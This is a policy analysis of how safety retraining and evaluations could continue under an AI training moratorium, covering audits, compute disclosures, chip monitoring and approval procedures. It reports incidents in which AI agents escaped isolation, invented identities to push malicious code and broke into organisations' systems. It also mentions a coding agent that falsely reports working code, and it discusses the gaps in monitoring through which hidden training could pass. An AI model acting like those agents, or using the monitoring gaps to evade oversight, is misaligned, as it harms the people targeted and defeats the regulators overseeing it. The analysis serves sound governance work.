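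Two other testers reported incidents that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests run with an outside partner.

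The causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. An unconditional exemption for "safety testing" would have covered all three tests.

### Conditions for a testing exemption

Isolation is the most obvious condition. The regulator could limit tests of dangerous skills to approved sites, where someone checks every connection before a test begins and a monitor can stop a run. Internet access would need a written justification, as AISI now requires of its own staff. But isolation makes tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, so testers working in complete isolation may underestimate a model. Approved sites would also be expensive for small evaluators and universities.

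The July incident suggests that testers should also check that every task has a solution. This is hard because experts can't always tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. If testers kept only the tasks that some model had already solved, they would lose the hardest ones, which are the most informative about frontier capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, to make assessments more objective. Under a moratorium, this would also keep developers from learning which prompts, tools and data raise a model's scores. But developers are often the best at elicitation, and METR assumes in its guidelines that AI companies have much better agent software than it does. The regulator could have developers give their tools to the testers and receive only the scores and a description of any faults in return. Staff who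 moved from testing to development would need a waiting period, which would make testing a less attractive job.

The test copies need stricter controls than the model in service because they have no refusals and may have extra skills. Deleting them after each test removes the risk of theft if no other copy exists. But testers may need the same copy again when better tools appear or when someone disputes a result. They could keep the fine-tuning data and settings in sealed storage and rebuild the copy from the reference version. Rebuilding would take more computation, and a leak of the settings would help anyone who already had the weights, but it avoids keeping a dangerous model ready for use. A copy involved in an incident is an exception, since investigators will want to run it. OpenAI, for example, quarantined its model rather than deleting it.

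A ban on training with transcripts of successful attempts would stop the easiest kind of reuse. It would place little burden on honest testers, because METR's guidelines already say that nobody should train a model on solutions to the test tasks. The ban should also cover the task environments. Records of misbehaviour are harder to deal with. Developers could use them to teach models to stay within their instructions, but a transcript of an agent breaking into a real company may also teach a model how to do it. The regulator could allow such records for listed kinds of safety retraining, provided the new version passed the no-gain test.

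Limits on computation should treat inference and fine-tuning separately. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the token budgets for the five main benchmarks allow each model up to about 55 billion tokens in total, counting repeated attempts. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that comes to at most 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than the reinforcement learning run in the earlier example. The real figure would be lower because many attempts end early. The limit on inference should be generous, because a tight one would bring back the low scores that these large budgets were meant to correct.

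Fine-tuning a test copy creates a more capable model, which is a good reason to set a low compute limit. But someone who stole the weights could ignore that limit, so testers who kept to it might never learn what stolen weights could do. Davidson and colleagues found that 1% of a model's training compute was enough for most improvements. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or five times the MIRI draft's ceiling for retraining. The regulator could let testers exceed the ceiling at an isolated site if they deleted the copy afterwards, but it would then be permitting the kind of run that the moratorium forbids everyone else.

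Publication rules face a similar conflict. McFadyen and colleagues urge evaluators to describe their methods explicitly, because a score means little without them. But anyone who uses a model can also use a published method to get more out of it. A workable rule would let testers publish scores, budgets and widely known methods, but have them send new methods to the regulator first. Outsiders could not then reproduce some results, and a company could dismiss an unwelcome score as the product of methods nobody can examine. A second official team could repeat the test to answer that complaint.

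### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers have a strong objection to all these restrictions, because test records are among the best evidence of how models misbehave. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching 141,006 stored evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. A rule requiring it to delete transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence of that incident before anyone found it.

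Outside investigators need even more access. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. METR had about 1,300 transcripts for its work on the Hugging Face incident, but its data was still missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

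This evidence favours sealed storage over deletion for transcripts. Approved researchers could study them at the testing site and publish what they learned about a model's behaviour, without taking the files away or using them for training. They would still remember any useful tricks they read, so a determined company could hire one of them to learn what the transcripts contain. Such a leak would be slower and less complete than copying a dataset, which takes minutes, and accepting that risk seems better than having no record of the next incident.

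The arrangement would be worst for researchers outside the large institutions. A doctoral student with a new idea for detecting deception may need thousands of transcripts for several months, and may want to train a small detector on them. A strict ban on reuse would prevent that training, even though the detector would never write code or attack a computer. The regulator could permit training on sealed records when the result is a narrow classifier that stays on the site until someone has examined it. Companies would want the same permission for their misuse classifiers, and they have a good case.

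## Reporting, audits and inspection of permitted work

Outsiders need a way to check whether a company that is permitted to retrain a model has kept to the terms of its permission. The company can declare the work in advance, keep records for an auditor, or let inspectors monitor its chips and read its files. Inspectors need much less access to establish that a company is training a model than to establish what it is training the model to do, and enforcing a rule that allows only safety retraining requires them to establish both.

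### One retraining run under the MIRI draft

Suppose a company wants to stop its AI agents from exceeding their instructions. It plans a reinforcement learning run that uses 20 billion tokens of attempts to train a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for a run of that size, though the run is well under the ceiling for older models.

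Before the run starts, the company's government has to report it to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. The body's staff read the files under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure system the body has approved. A log records their access, and the site must have safeguards against copying. If staff don't get enough access, the body can refuse the run.

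Reinforcement learning data is hard to submit in advance because the model generates much of it during the run. The company can submit the prompts and the scoring program beforehand, since they show what it intends to reward, and file the model's attempts afterwards. Article IV makes no separate provision for this, so an annex would have to.

Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and both must be at the facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. Either can refuse or demand changes, even if the company is French and the fault is urgent. The article sets no deadline and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so an inspector could hold up a competitor's security fix for months without breaking the agreement.

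Training rarely goes exactly to plan, so the technical body also approves a set of small changes in advance, and the company reports each one to it when making the change. The draft gives no examples. The set could sensibly include restarting from a checkpoint after a chip fails and removing a task that turns out to have no solution, but not adding a thousand programming problems, even though that might change fewer lines of code.

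While the run continues, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs. It would have to work fast, because a thousand H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would finish this run in about 11 hours. Staff who asked for a checkpoint the next morning would receive the finished model. The approval could instead require the run to stop at set points until someone has tested the latest checkpoint.

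The technical body can ask for the final model too, but Article IV requires no further approval before release. Both signatures come before training, when nobody can know how the model will turn out. An agreement with a no-gain rule would need another signature after testers have compared the new version with the reference version. The inspectors could then record a hash of the weights that passed, and the company could deploy only those weights.

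Companies do not have to report training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Much safety retraining and a good deal of small capability work would therefore appear only in their own records.

### Disclosing how a company uses its computation

A verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is a company's regular report of how it uses its computation, checked by an independent auditor. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI development needs such reports. Even a simple rule that training runs need approval works only if nobody is training on chips that the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore have to establish that the company used its visible computation as it claims and that it has no hidden computation.

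In the version Larsen and Dean propose, the company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Answering customers | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the conversation |
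| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output goes into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the jobs monitored |

The log leaves out transcripts that customer contracts forbid the company to keep. For retraining, the most useful part of the log may be the links between jobs. Suppose an employee's coding agent launches an experiment, the experiment produces a set of practice problems, and next month's safety update trains on them. None of the three jobs looks important alone, but an auditor can follow the links back from the update and ask why the update needed those problems.

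The company then uses both AI and people to classify each job as capabilities work or something else. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, because counting every hour equally would understate the work done on the fastest chips. It also estimates how much capacity stood idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet switched on.

Larsen and Dean's example company discloses 64% for capabilities research, 4% for non-capabilities research and 7% for idle chips. A refusal fine-tune would be counted in the 4%. If the update also rewarded correct answers, it would be counted in the 64% and could not be distinguished from other capabilities research.

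An outside auditor checks the figures, and the company publishes them, perhaps every two weeks. The company also publishes the method, the chip conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computation it used.

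A sample of 30 is more likely to include a large run than a small one. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed performs about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. If 4% of that, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is labelled as non-capabilities research, a mislabelled run of 10^23 FLOP would make up about 5% of the category, and the sample would include it about 80% of the time. The sample would include a run of 10^22 FLOP only about 15% of the time. Whoever reviews the sample would still have to recognise from the run's description that the label was wrong.

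Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect this to produce a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive who is liable for the numbers will want to be sure of them. It would be less effective against executives who lie on purpose or staff who hide work from leadership.

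### What a 6% error would hide

Larsen and Dean don't consider this basic method strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies good reasons to get around it. Two of their main worries are mislabeled capabilities work and work done on somebody else's chips. Both can happen without an outright lie. For example, if a bonus or a legal limit depends on the capabilities share, staff will tend to classify doubtful cases in whichever way suits them.

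They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. They base this number on their own argument about what stronger audits could achieve, not on a trial. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal. A regulator could test the number by having a team hide a known amount of capability work in a cooperating company's logs and counting how much the auditors find.

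Even if the estimate is right, it suits a slowdown much better than a halt. Suppose the 6% is a share of all the company's computation. Under a 15% cap on capabilities work, a cheating company might actually use 21%, which is still far below the example company's 66% (including the customer conversations it trains on). Under a halt, 6% would give a company with 100,000 H100s about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week. That is 14 times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a retraining run, and more than twice what DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning that produced R1. To enforce such a ceiling, auditors would have to examine individual runs as well as shares of computation.

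The shares would still be useful during a halt, because they can show whether a company keeps doing research between approved runs. Lifland warns that someone could steal the unused methods that accumulate in the meantime. With a safety update every few months, a company could regularly use what it had learned, unless the approved list of techniques excluded the new methods.

### What outsiders can observe

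Some checks, such as measuring a chip's electric current, don't depend on a company's own records. A chip draws current differently when it trains a model than when it runs one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current during idling, inference and training. The recordings were made with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and measures its current.

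Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and treated anything unlike it as suspicious, so an inspector using this method doesn't need examples of cheating in advance. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the model caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

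It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm gives only a rough idea of the rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, and would need to know what a typical false alarm looks like before accusing anyone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing to learn this, along with an agreed investigation process that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

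Permitted retraining creates a more serious problem for this kind of monitoring. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Under an agreement that allowed safety retraining on any chip, the recording would include training by design. The company could instead set aside certain chips for approved retraining and use the others only for inference, so that an alarm from the others would still indicate possible hidden training.

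Inspectors can also monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps, devices that read the traffic passing through a cable, on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the underlying data for any hash. If the operator hands over different data, the hashes won't match. An auditor could use this to check whether the training data a company declared is the data that entered the data centre.

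*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of such taps at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the links inside the data centre would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site. Those links carry so much traffic that inspectors would probably sample it at random. A large training run is easiest to see there, because its chips constantly exchange updates to the weights.

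A third approach is to repeat some of the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with a sealed environment that re-runs jobs and discloses only what both sides agreed on beforehand. To check inference, the auditor gives the declared model the same input and compares the outputs. Training is harder to repeat because rounding varies between types of chip and the small differences grow, so even an honest company's run may not reproduce exactly. An auditor could re-run a short stretch between two checkpoints on the same type of chip and accept small deviations.

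| Evidence | Separates training from inference? | Separates safety retraining from other retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric current | Yes, in Kimpson's experiment | No |
| Traffic between chips | Probably, for large runs | No |
| Re-running declared work | Yes | Only if the auditor can read the data and scoring |
| Training code and data | Yes | Often |
| Finished model | No | Partly, by showing whether capability rose |

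Inspectors who only monitor chips from outside can't tell whether a company is rewarding a model for refusals or for correct olympiad answers. Long attempts at mathematics problems might change the pattern of current the chips draw, but so would long conversations about a user's delusions. To tell the two runs apart, inspectors need the prompts and the scoring, or at least the resulting model.

Outside observation is more helpful in enforcing limits on size. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split up or modify their jobs to avoid regulation. Such detection would help regulators enforce a cumulative limit on retraining.

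Researchers are paying growing attention to checks that establish only that chips are running permitted models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) thinks such checks could support a global pause on training but warns against relying on them alone. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, such as safety retraining. If governments can verify only inference, they will have to either forbid safety retraining or trust the companies that do it.

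### Reading the plans, code and data

Several of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists could show what a retraining run is for. One is pre-registration, in which a company files its research plans before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental breaches. It would also make deliberate breaches harder to excuse, since a company that skipped registration couldn't claim it had misunderstood the rules. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so a company that honestly registers a plan to improve refusals may end up with a better training method.

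Another option is to have an AI system read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system could report only a finding, for example that a file implements a new training algorithm, without showing the file to a human inspector. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that every review covered all the code, that the reviewing system is competent, and that nobody can manipulate it.

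Code review works best when an ordinary program scores the answers. A reviewer can easily recognise a script that compares a number with the answer to an olympiad problem. But companies often score answers with another AI model, and its scoring criteria are in its weights, not in the code that calls it. Auditors would have to give that model pairs of answers and see which it scores higher. If it consistently scores the cleverer solution above the safer one, the run is not just safety retraining.

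Inspectors could also review the training data. Scher notes that methods for proving which data a developer used to train a model still need research, and that it is hard to define an improvement in data. A crude numerical rule may be easier to apply. Scher gives the example of a rule to prevent models that can do AI research, which would limit programming to 5% of the training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. A similar rule could apply to safety retraining, but it would hinder some of the most important work, because developers have to train a coding agent on coding tasks to teach it to stop when a task is broken.

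Resident auditors could learn things that aren't in a company's files, such as which of ten trial versions the researchers chose and what they said about it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at selected AI companies. The auditors would also learn a company's most valuable methods, and might in time become too friendly with its staff.

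Capability tests can't replace this access, but they can help inspectors decide where to look. If a safety update raises a model's programming score by 4 points, inspectors can examine the update's data, scoring and rejected trial versions to find out why. They will learn little if the company has kept none of these, so the duty to keep records is as important as the test.

### Research on a few chips

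Some forbidden research is too small for any of these methods to find. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half the computing power that the MIRI draft lets people keep outside monitored sites, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the computation at which a training run needs approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small worldwide.

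The other half needed more, and developing an idea on a few chips doesn't prove that it works at scale. Developers report that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a group working in secret would eventually want more chips than it could easily hide. Scher therefore puts a high value on checking training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which may have come from hidden research.

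During a halt, approved retraining would be some of the only substantial training on large clusters, so it would be an obvious place to try out a new method. A reviewer who finds an unfamiliar technique in a safety update should ask where it came from, even if it makes the model safer. This check can't catch a method that people both develop and use in a secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips but hardly any scientists.

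### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to help most in detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

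Whistleblowers can also help with declared work, since they may know what a run was really for. For example, an engineer may have been in the meeting where managers decided to add programming problems to a "refusal update". Companies could have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. Scher doubts this would stop a highly competent cheat, but it would take little effort. Neither method helps when everyone sincerely believes the work is safety research, because nobody would see anything to report.

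Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research, few enough to make interviews practical. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the total effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

When a report or an interview raises suspicion, inspectors have to visit the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which can't refuse. No country has ever used this right. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, or governments may have been unwilling to make the accusation, but we can't tell which from the record.

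Scher and colleagues also provide for challenge inspections, which the treaty's executive council would have to approve. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and take its proactive decisions by consensus. Read on its own, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, which would make challenge inspections much less useful. The drafters should state that the country under suspicion has no vote.

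The draft's rules for chips would make such visits easier. Countries would register every sizeable cluster within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and count broken chips as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. The rules might also require that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A company can't easily move a thousand chips in that time, but it can delete a dataset in minutes. Inspectors investigating a retraining run therefore need records made before they set out, such as the network hashes or a copy of the job log that the company can't alter.

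### Secrecy, cost and readiness

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors could both examine a company's training code and data. They would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they could remember what they read. A company whose lead depends on its post-training methods may decide that a safety update isn't worth that exposure. The training data may also contain other sensitive material, such as medical details about users or explanations of how to make a weapon.

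Automated review would reduce this exposure if both sides trusted the reviewing system. But the less detail the system discloses, the more the country that didn't build it has to accept its findings without being able to check them. A reasonable compromise is to begin with an automated review and let human inspectors open particular files when it reports a problem, under rules both sides agreed on in advance.

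Thorough audits may also cost more than the work they check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the message board held 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, and still doubted whether the AI had reported the evidence correctly. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 11-hour retraining run above would cost about $34,000, or a twelfth as much. A regulator could afford to examine some runs in that depth, but probably not all of them.

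The available tools are at very different stages.

| Tool | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels, interviews, signed statements | Governments could introduce them now |
| Advance reports and resident auditors | Possible now, given secure reading rooms and enough qualified staff |
| AI code review | Companies use it to find bugs, but would have to adapt it to look for violations |
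| VCAD | A proposal, with an untested estimate of its error |
| Network taps | Probably feasible to add to existing data centres |
| Monitoring of electric current | One published experiment with promising results |
| Proof of which data trained a model | Still a research problem |

After inspectors approve a retrained model, the company may be able to use cryptography to show that customers are getting the approved version. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on a method by which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. These proofs would not show how the company had trained the model.

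*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference already have a commercial basis, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls that developers build into a model. A regulator should therefore check that those controls still work after every retraining run, including one for safety.

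David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If so, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres until the tools were ready, and relying on inspectors and satellites in the meantime. That assessment concerns agreements between countries that expect each other to cheat. A national moratorium could start with less capable tools, because a government can subpoena a company's records and prosecute its executives for lying.

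With today's tools, inspectors would have to check a safety retraining run mainly by reading files and questioning staff at the site. That is practical for a few dozen large runs a year at a handful of locations, but not for thousands of small ones. The number of runs an agreement can safely permit therefore depends partly on how many inspectors both sides can train and trust.

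## Deciding individual requests: a procedure with worked cases

A regulator with few inspectors can't examine every safety fix in depth, so it has to pick out the requests that deserve a close look and let the others proceed. American regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices already do this, and an AI regulator could borrow much from their rules.

### Changing a nuclear plant without a licence amendment

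Every American nuclear power plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how its equipment and procedures would handle accidents. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), lets the operator depart from that description without a licence amendment unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. The table groups the criteria, with a suggested counterpart for AI models.

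| The operator needs an amendment if the change would | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of a known accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a known malfunction (four criteria) | Raise a score on an agreed test by more than the margin |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria) | Give the model a kind of ability that the reference version lacks |
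| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Exceed a fixed limit on computation or on a dangerous skill |
| Depart from the method of analysis in the safety report | Replace the agreed tests, prompts or scoring |

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump. If the new pump is as reliable as the old one and moves as much water, the operator can install it. But if its electronic controller could stop several pumps at once, and the safety report doesn't cover that, the operator needs an amendment.

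The criterion about methods keeps an operator from making a change look harmless by calculating its effects differently. An operator may still alter the method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. A comment that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to gives the example of a calculation whose results differ by less than 1% between two computers, which is within the calculation's margin of error.

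The operator makes the decision, writes down the reasons and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator could run the plant with a wrongly classified change for up to two years before the NRC reads about it, unless a resident inspector notices first. The NRC also limited what operators can call maintenance. Connecting new equipment to the power supply for safety systems doesn't count, nor does adopting a new fuel design.

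### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A company that sells software for spotting suspicious moles will want to retrain it as new photographs arrive, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* removes that requirement for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already accepted.

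FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new images or accepting images from another make of camera.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
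- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The company keeps its test data away from the people who develop the software. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a company needs a new submission for any change that is outside the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan risks an injunction or the seizure of its products.

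The two systems treat accumulated changes differently. Under the nuclear rule, an operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so many small increases in risk could each count as minimal. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. An AI regulator should follow the FDA's approach, for the same reason that the no-gain test uses a fixed reference version.

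Both systems would need changes to fit a moratorium. The FDA wants devices to improve, so its acceptance criteria mainly set a minimum for performance. A safety update under a moratorium needs a minimum for safety and a maximum for capability. The nuclear rule depends on engineers predicting a change's effects before making it. Nobody can do that reliably for a training run, so the regulator has to decide twice, once before training and again before release.

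### Four tracks

The illustrative procedure below combines elements of both systems with the computation limits in the MIRI draft. Its deadlines, including the five-day wait, are examples.

| Track | Requests it covers | When work may start |
|---|---|---|
| Notify only | Work that leaves the main model's weights, tools and token limits unchanged | At once, with written reasons on file |
| Presumed approval | Retraining that follows a change plan the regulator has accepted | After five working days, unless the regulator objects |
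| Full review | Retraining outside such a plan, and every run above 10^22 FLOP | After written approval |
| Refusal | Runs above 10^23 FLOP without a special exception, and work that mainly raises or spreads general capability | Not in this form |

A developer that retrains a model for public use must also pass the no-gain test before releasing it, whichever track the request took. A request moves to full review if it meets any of the AI counterparts to the nuclear criteria, even if the developer labelled it routine.

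A change plan for refusal training might allow twelve fine-tunes a year of at most 2 × 10^20 FLOP each, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in total. It would specify the kind of training examples and the tests to be run, and exclude mathematics and programming data. The regulator would review the plan once instead of reviewing twelve separate requests.

### Seven requests

Suppose a company maintains a model with 100 billion active parameters and submits seven requests. The middle columns show how each request would be decided if the only limit were on computation, measured capability or purpose.

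| Request | FLOP | Computation | Capability | Purpose | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving-software fix | No training | Pass | Pass | Pass | Notify only |
| Separate misuse classifier | 2 × 10^20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Notify only |
| Refusal fine-tune | 1.2 × 10^20 | Pass | Probable pass | Pass | Presumed approval |
| Reinforcement learning against deception in coding tasks | 8 × 10^21 | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Full review |
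| Knowledge update | 3 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Doubtful | Pass | Full review |
| Distillation into a smaller model | 6 × 10^21 or 2.6 × 10^22 | Depends on the counting rule | Depends on the reference version | Fail | Refusal |
| Fine-tuning a test copy for a biology evaluation | 6 × 10^20 | Pass | Certain fail | Pass | Full review |

**Serving-software fix.** The company wants to fix a flaw that could let one customer read another's conversations. It can do so immediately and report it later. If the same software release also let the model run ten times as long on each answer, that change would need full review because it could raise capability without any training. The NRC similarly excludes new electrical loads from maintenance.

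**Misuse classifier.** Training a billion-parameter classifier on a billion tokens of conversations takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Having the main model read and label those conversations takes another 2 × 10^20 FLOP, but the total is still small. The classifier only outputs a risk score, and the company can switch it off if it blocks too many harmless requests. A classifier that could also write text would need closer review.

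**Refusal fine-tune.** This request fits the change plan, so the company files it and waits five days. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish the training in about five minutes. Nearly all the delay comes from the waiting period and the tests, so the deadlines affect users far more than the compute limit does. The testers should compare copies of the model that don't refuse, since the new refusals could otherwise hide a gain in capability.

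**Reinforcement learning against deception.** The company's coding agent sometimes falsely reports that its program works. The proposed training run is small enough to need no approval under the MIRI draft and is meant to make the agent more honest, but the agent will practise programming throughout. Of the procedure's tests, the request is therefore most likely to fail the one on capability.

Suppose the regulator allows a gain of 2 points in programming. Testers use 5,000 paired questions, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way, and check the model after each of eight stages. The results might look like this:

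| Version | False reports | Programming gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 20% | None | Already in use |
| After stage 3 | 8% | 1.0 point | Pass, since the gain is probably below 1.9 |
| After stage 4 | 7% | 1.6 points | Unclear, since the gain could be 2.5 |
| After stage 8 | 5% | 4.0 points | Fail |

The regulator could let the company release the version from stage 3, after a last test on new questions to rule out a lucky score. The no-gain rule leaves users worse off here, with a model that makes false reports 8% of the time instead of 5%. The company could apply to try again with tasks that teach less programming.

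**Knowledge update.** Training on 50 billion tokens of recent text takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The FDA treats retraining on new data of the same type as an ordinary planned change, but under a moratorium it is doubtful, because the company would be using much the same method as in pretraining and recent text includes new code and mathematics. A yearly update of this size would use up a total allowance of 10^23 FLOP in a little over three years.

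The regulator should ask why the company can't supply the facts through a database. If the company has a good reason, the regulator could approve a tenth of the data, limited to news and reference works. That would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP and leave less room for unrelated gains.

**Distillation.** The company wants to make its service cheaper by training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens generated by its larger model. Training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval under the MIRI draft, but generating the text takes another 2 × 10^22. The request crosses the approval threshold only if the regulator counts the compute used to generate the text as well as the training compute.

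The capability test is just as ambiguous. Suppose the large model scores 60% and the small one goes from 45% to 57%. The small model still scores 3 points below its teacher but 12 points above its own reference version. The regulator should compare the small model with its own reference version, because the result is a new general-purpose model that is much easier to copy and run in secret than the large one, and ten times cheaper to retrain.

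If the request is refused, customers keep paying more and the company keeps using more electricity. But no known safety fault goes unfixed, so a mistaken refusal does less harm here than in the other six cases.

**Biology test copy.** Testers want to fine-tune a copy on a billion tokens of biology to learn how dangerous a stolen model could become. The copy fails the no-gain test because the testers are deliberately trying to raise its score. The regulator should judge the copy by the conditions on the test site and ban its release. The nuclear rule, which applies the same criteria to unusual tests as to permanent changes, is a good precedent for fully reviewing the first such test. Later tests at the same site could get presumed approval.

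### The exception for larger runs

A biology test that simulates a well-equipped thief could need five times as much compute as the ceiling for retraining allows. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's head deems safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

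An exception can either allow runs above the general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The clause doesn't mention the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for older models. On a strict reading, it lifts only the ban it names, so the large biology run stays illegal. On a generous reading, a body that can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP can also allow a smaller one. The generous reading seems closer to what Scher and colleagues intended, since they list safety evaluations among their examples, but the clause should name both ceilings.

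A presumption of approval may also achieve little, because it comes from the technical body and the clause doesn't say whether it binds the American and Chinese inspectors, who must still approve each run. The clause could require an inspector who refuses an excepted run to give reasons within a set time.

The clause also sets no size limit on an excepted run and no end date for the exception. Each exception should therefore state the activity, the largest permitted run, the site, what happens to the weights and when the exception ends. Without these terms, a company could describe a very large training run as a medical project and keep the resulting general-purpose model.

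### Emergency fixes

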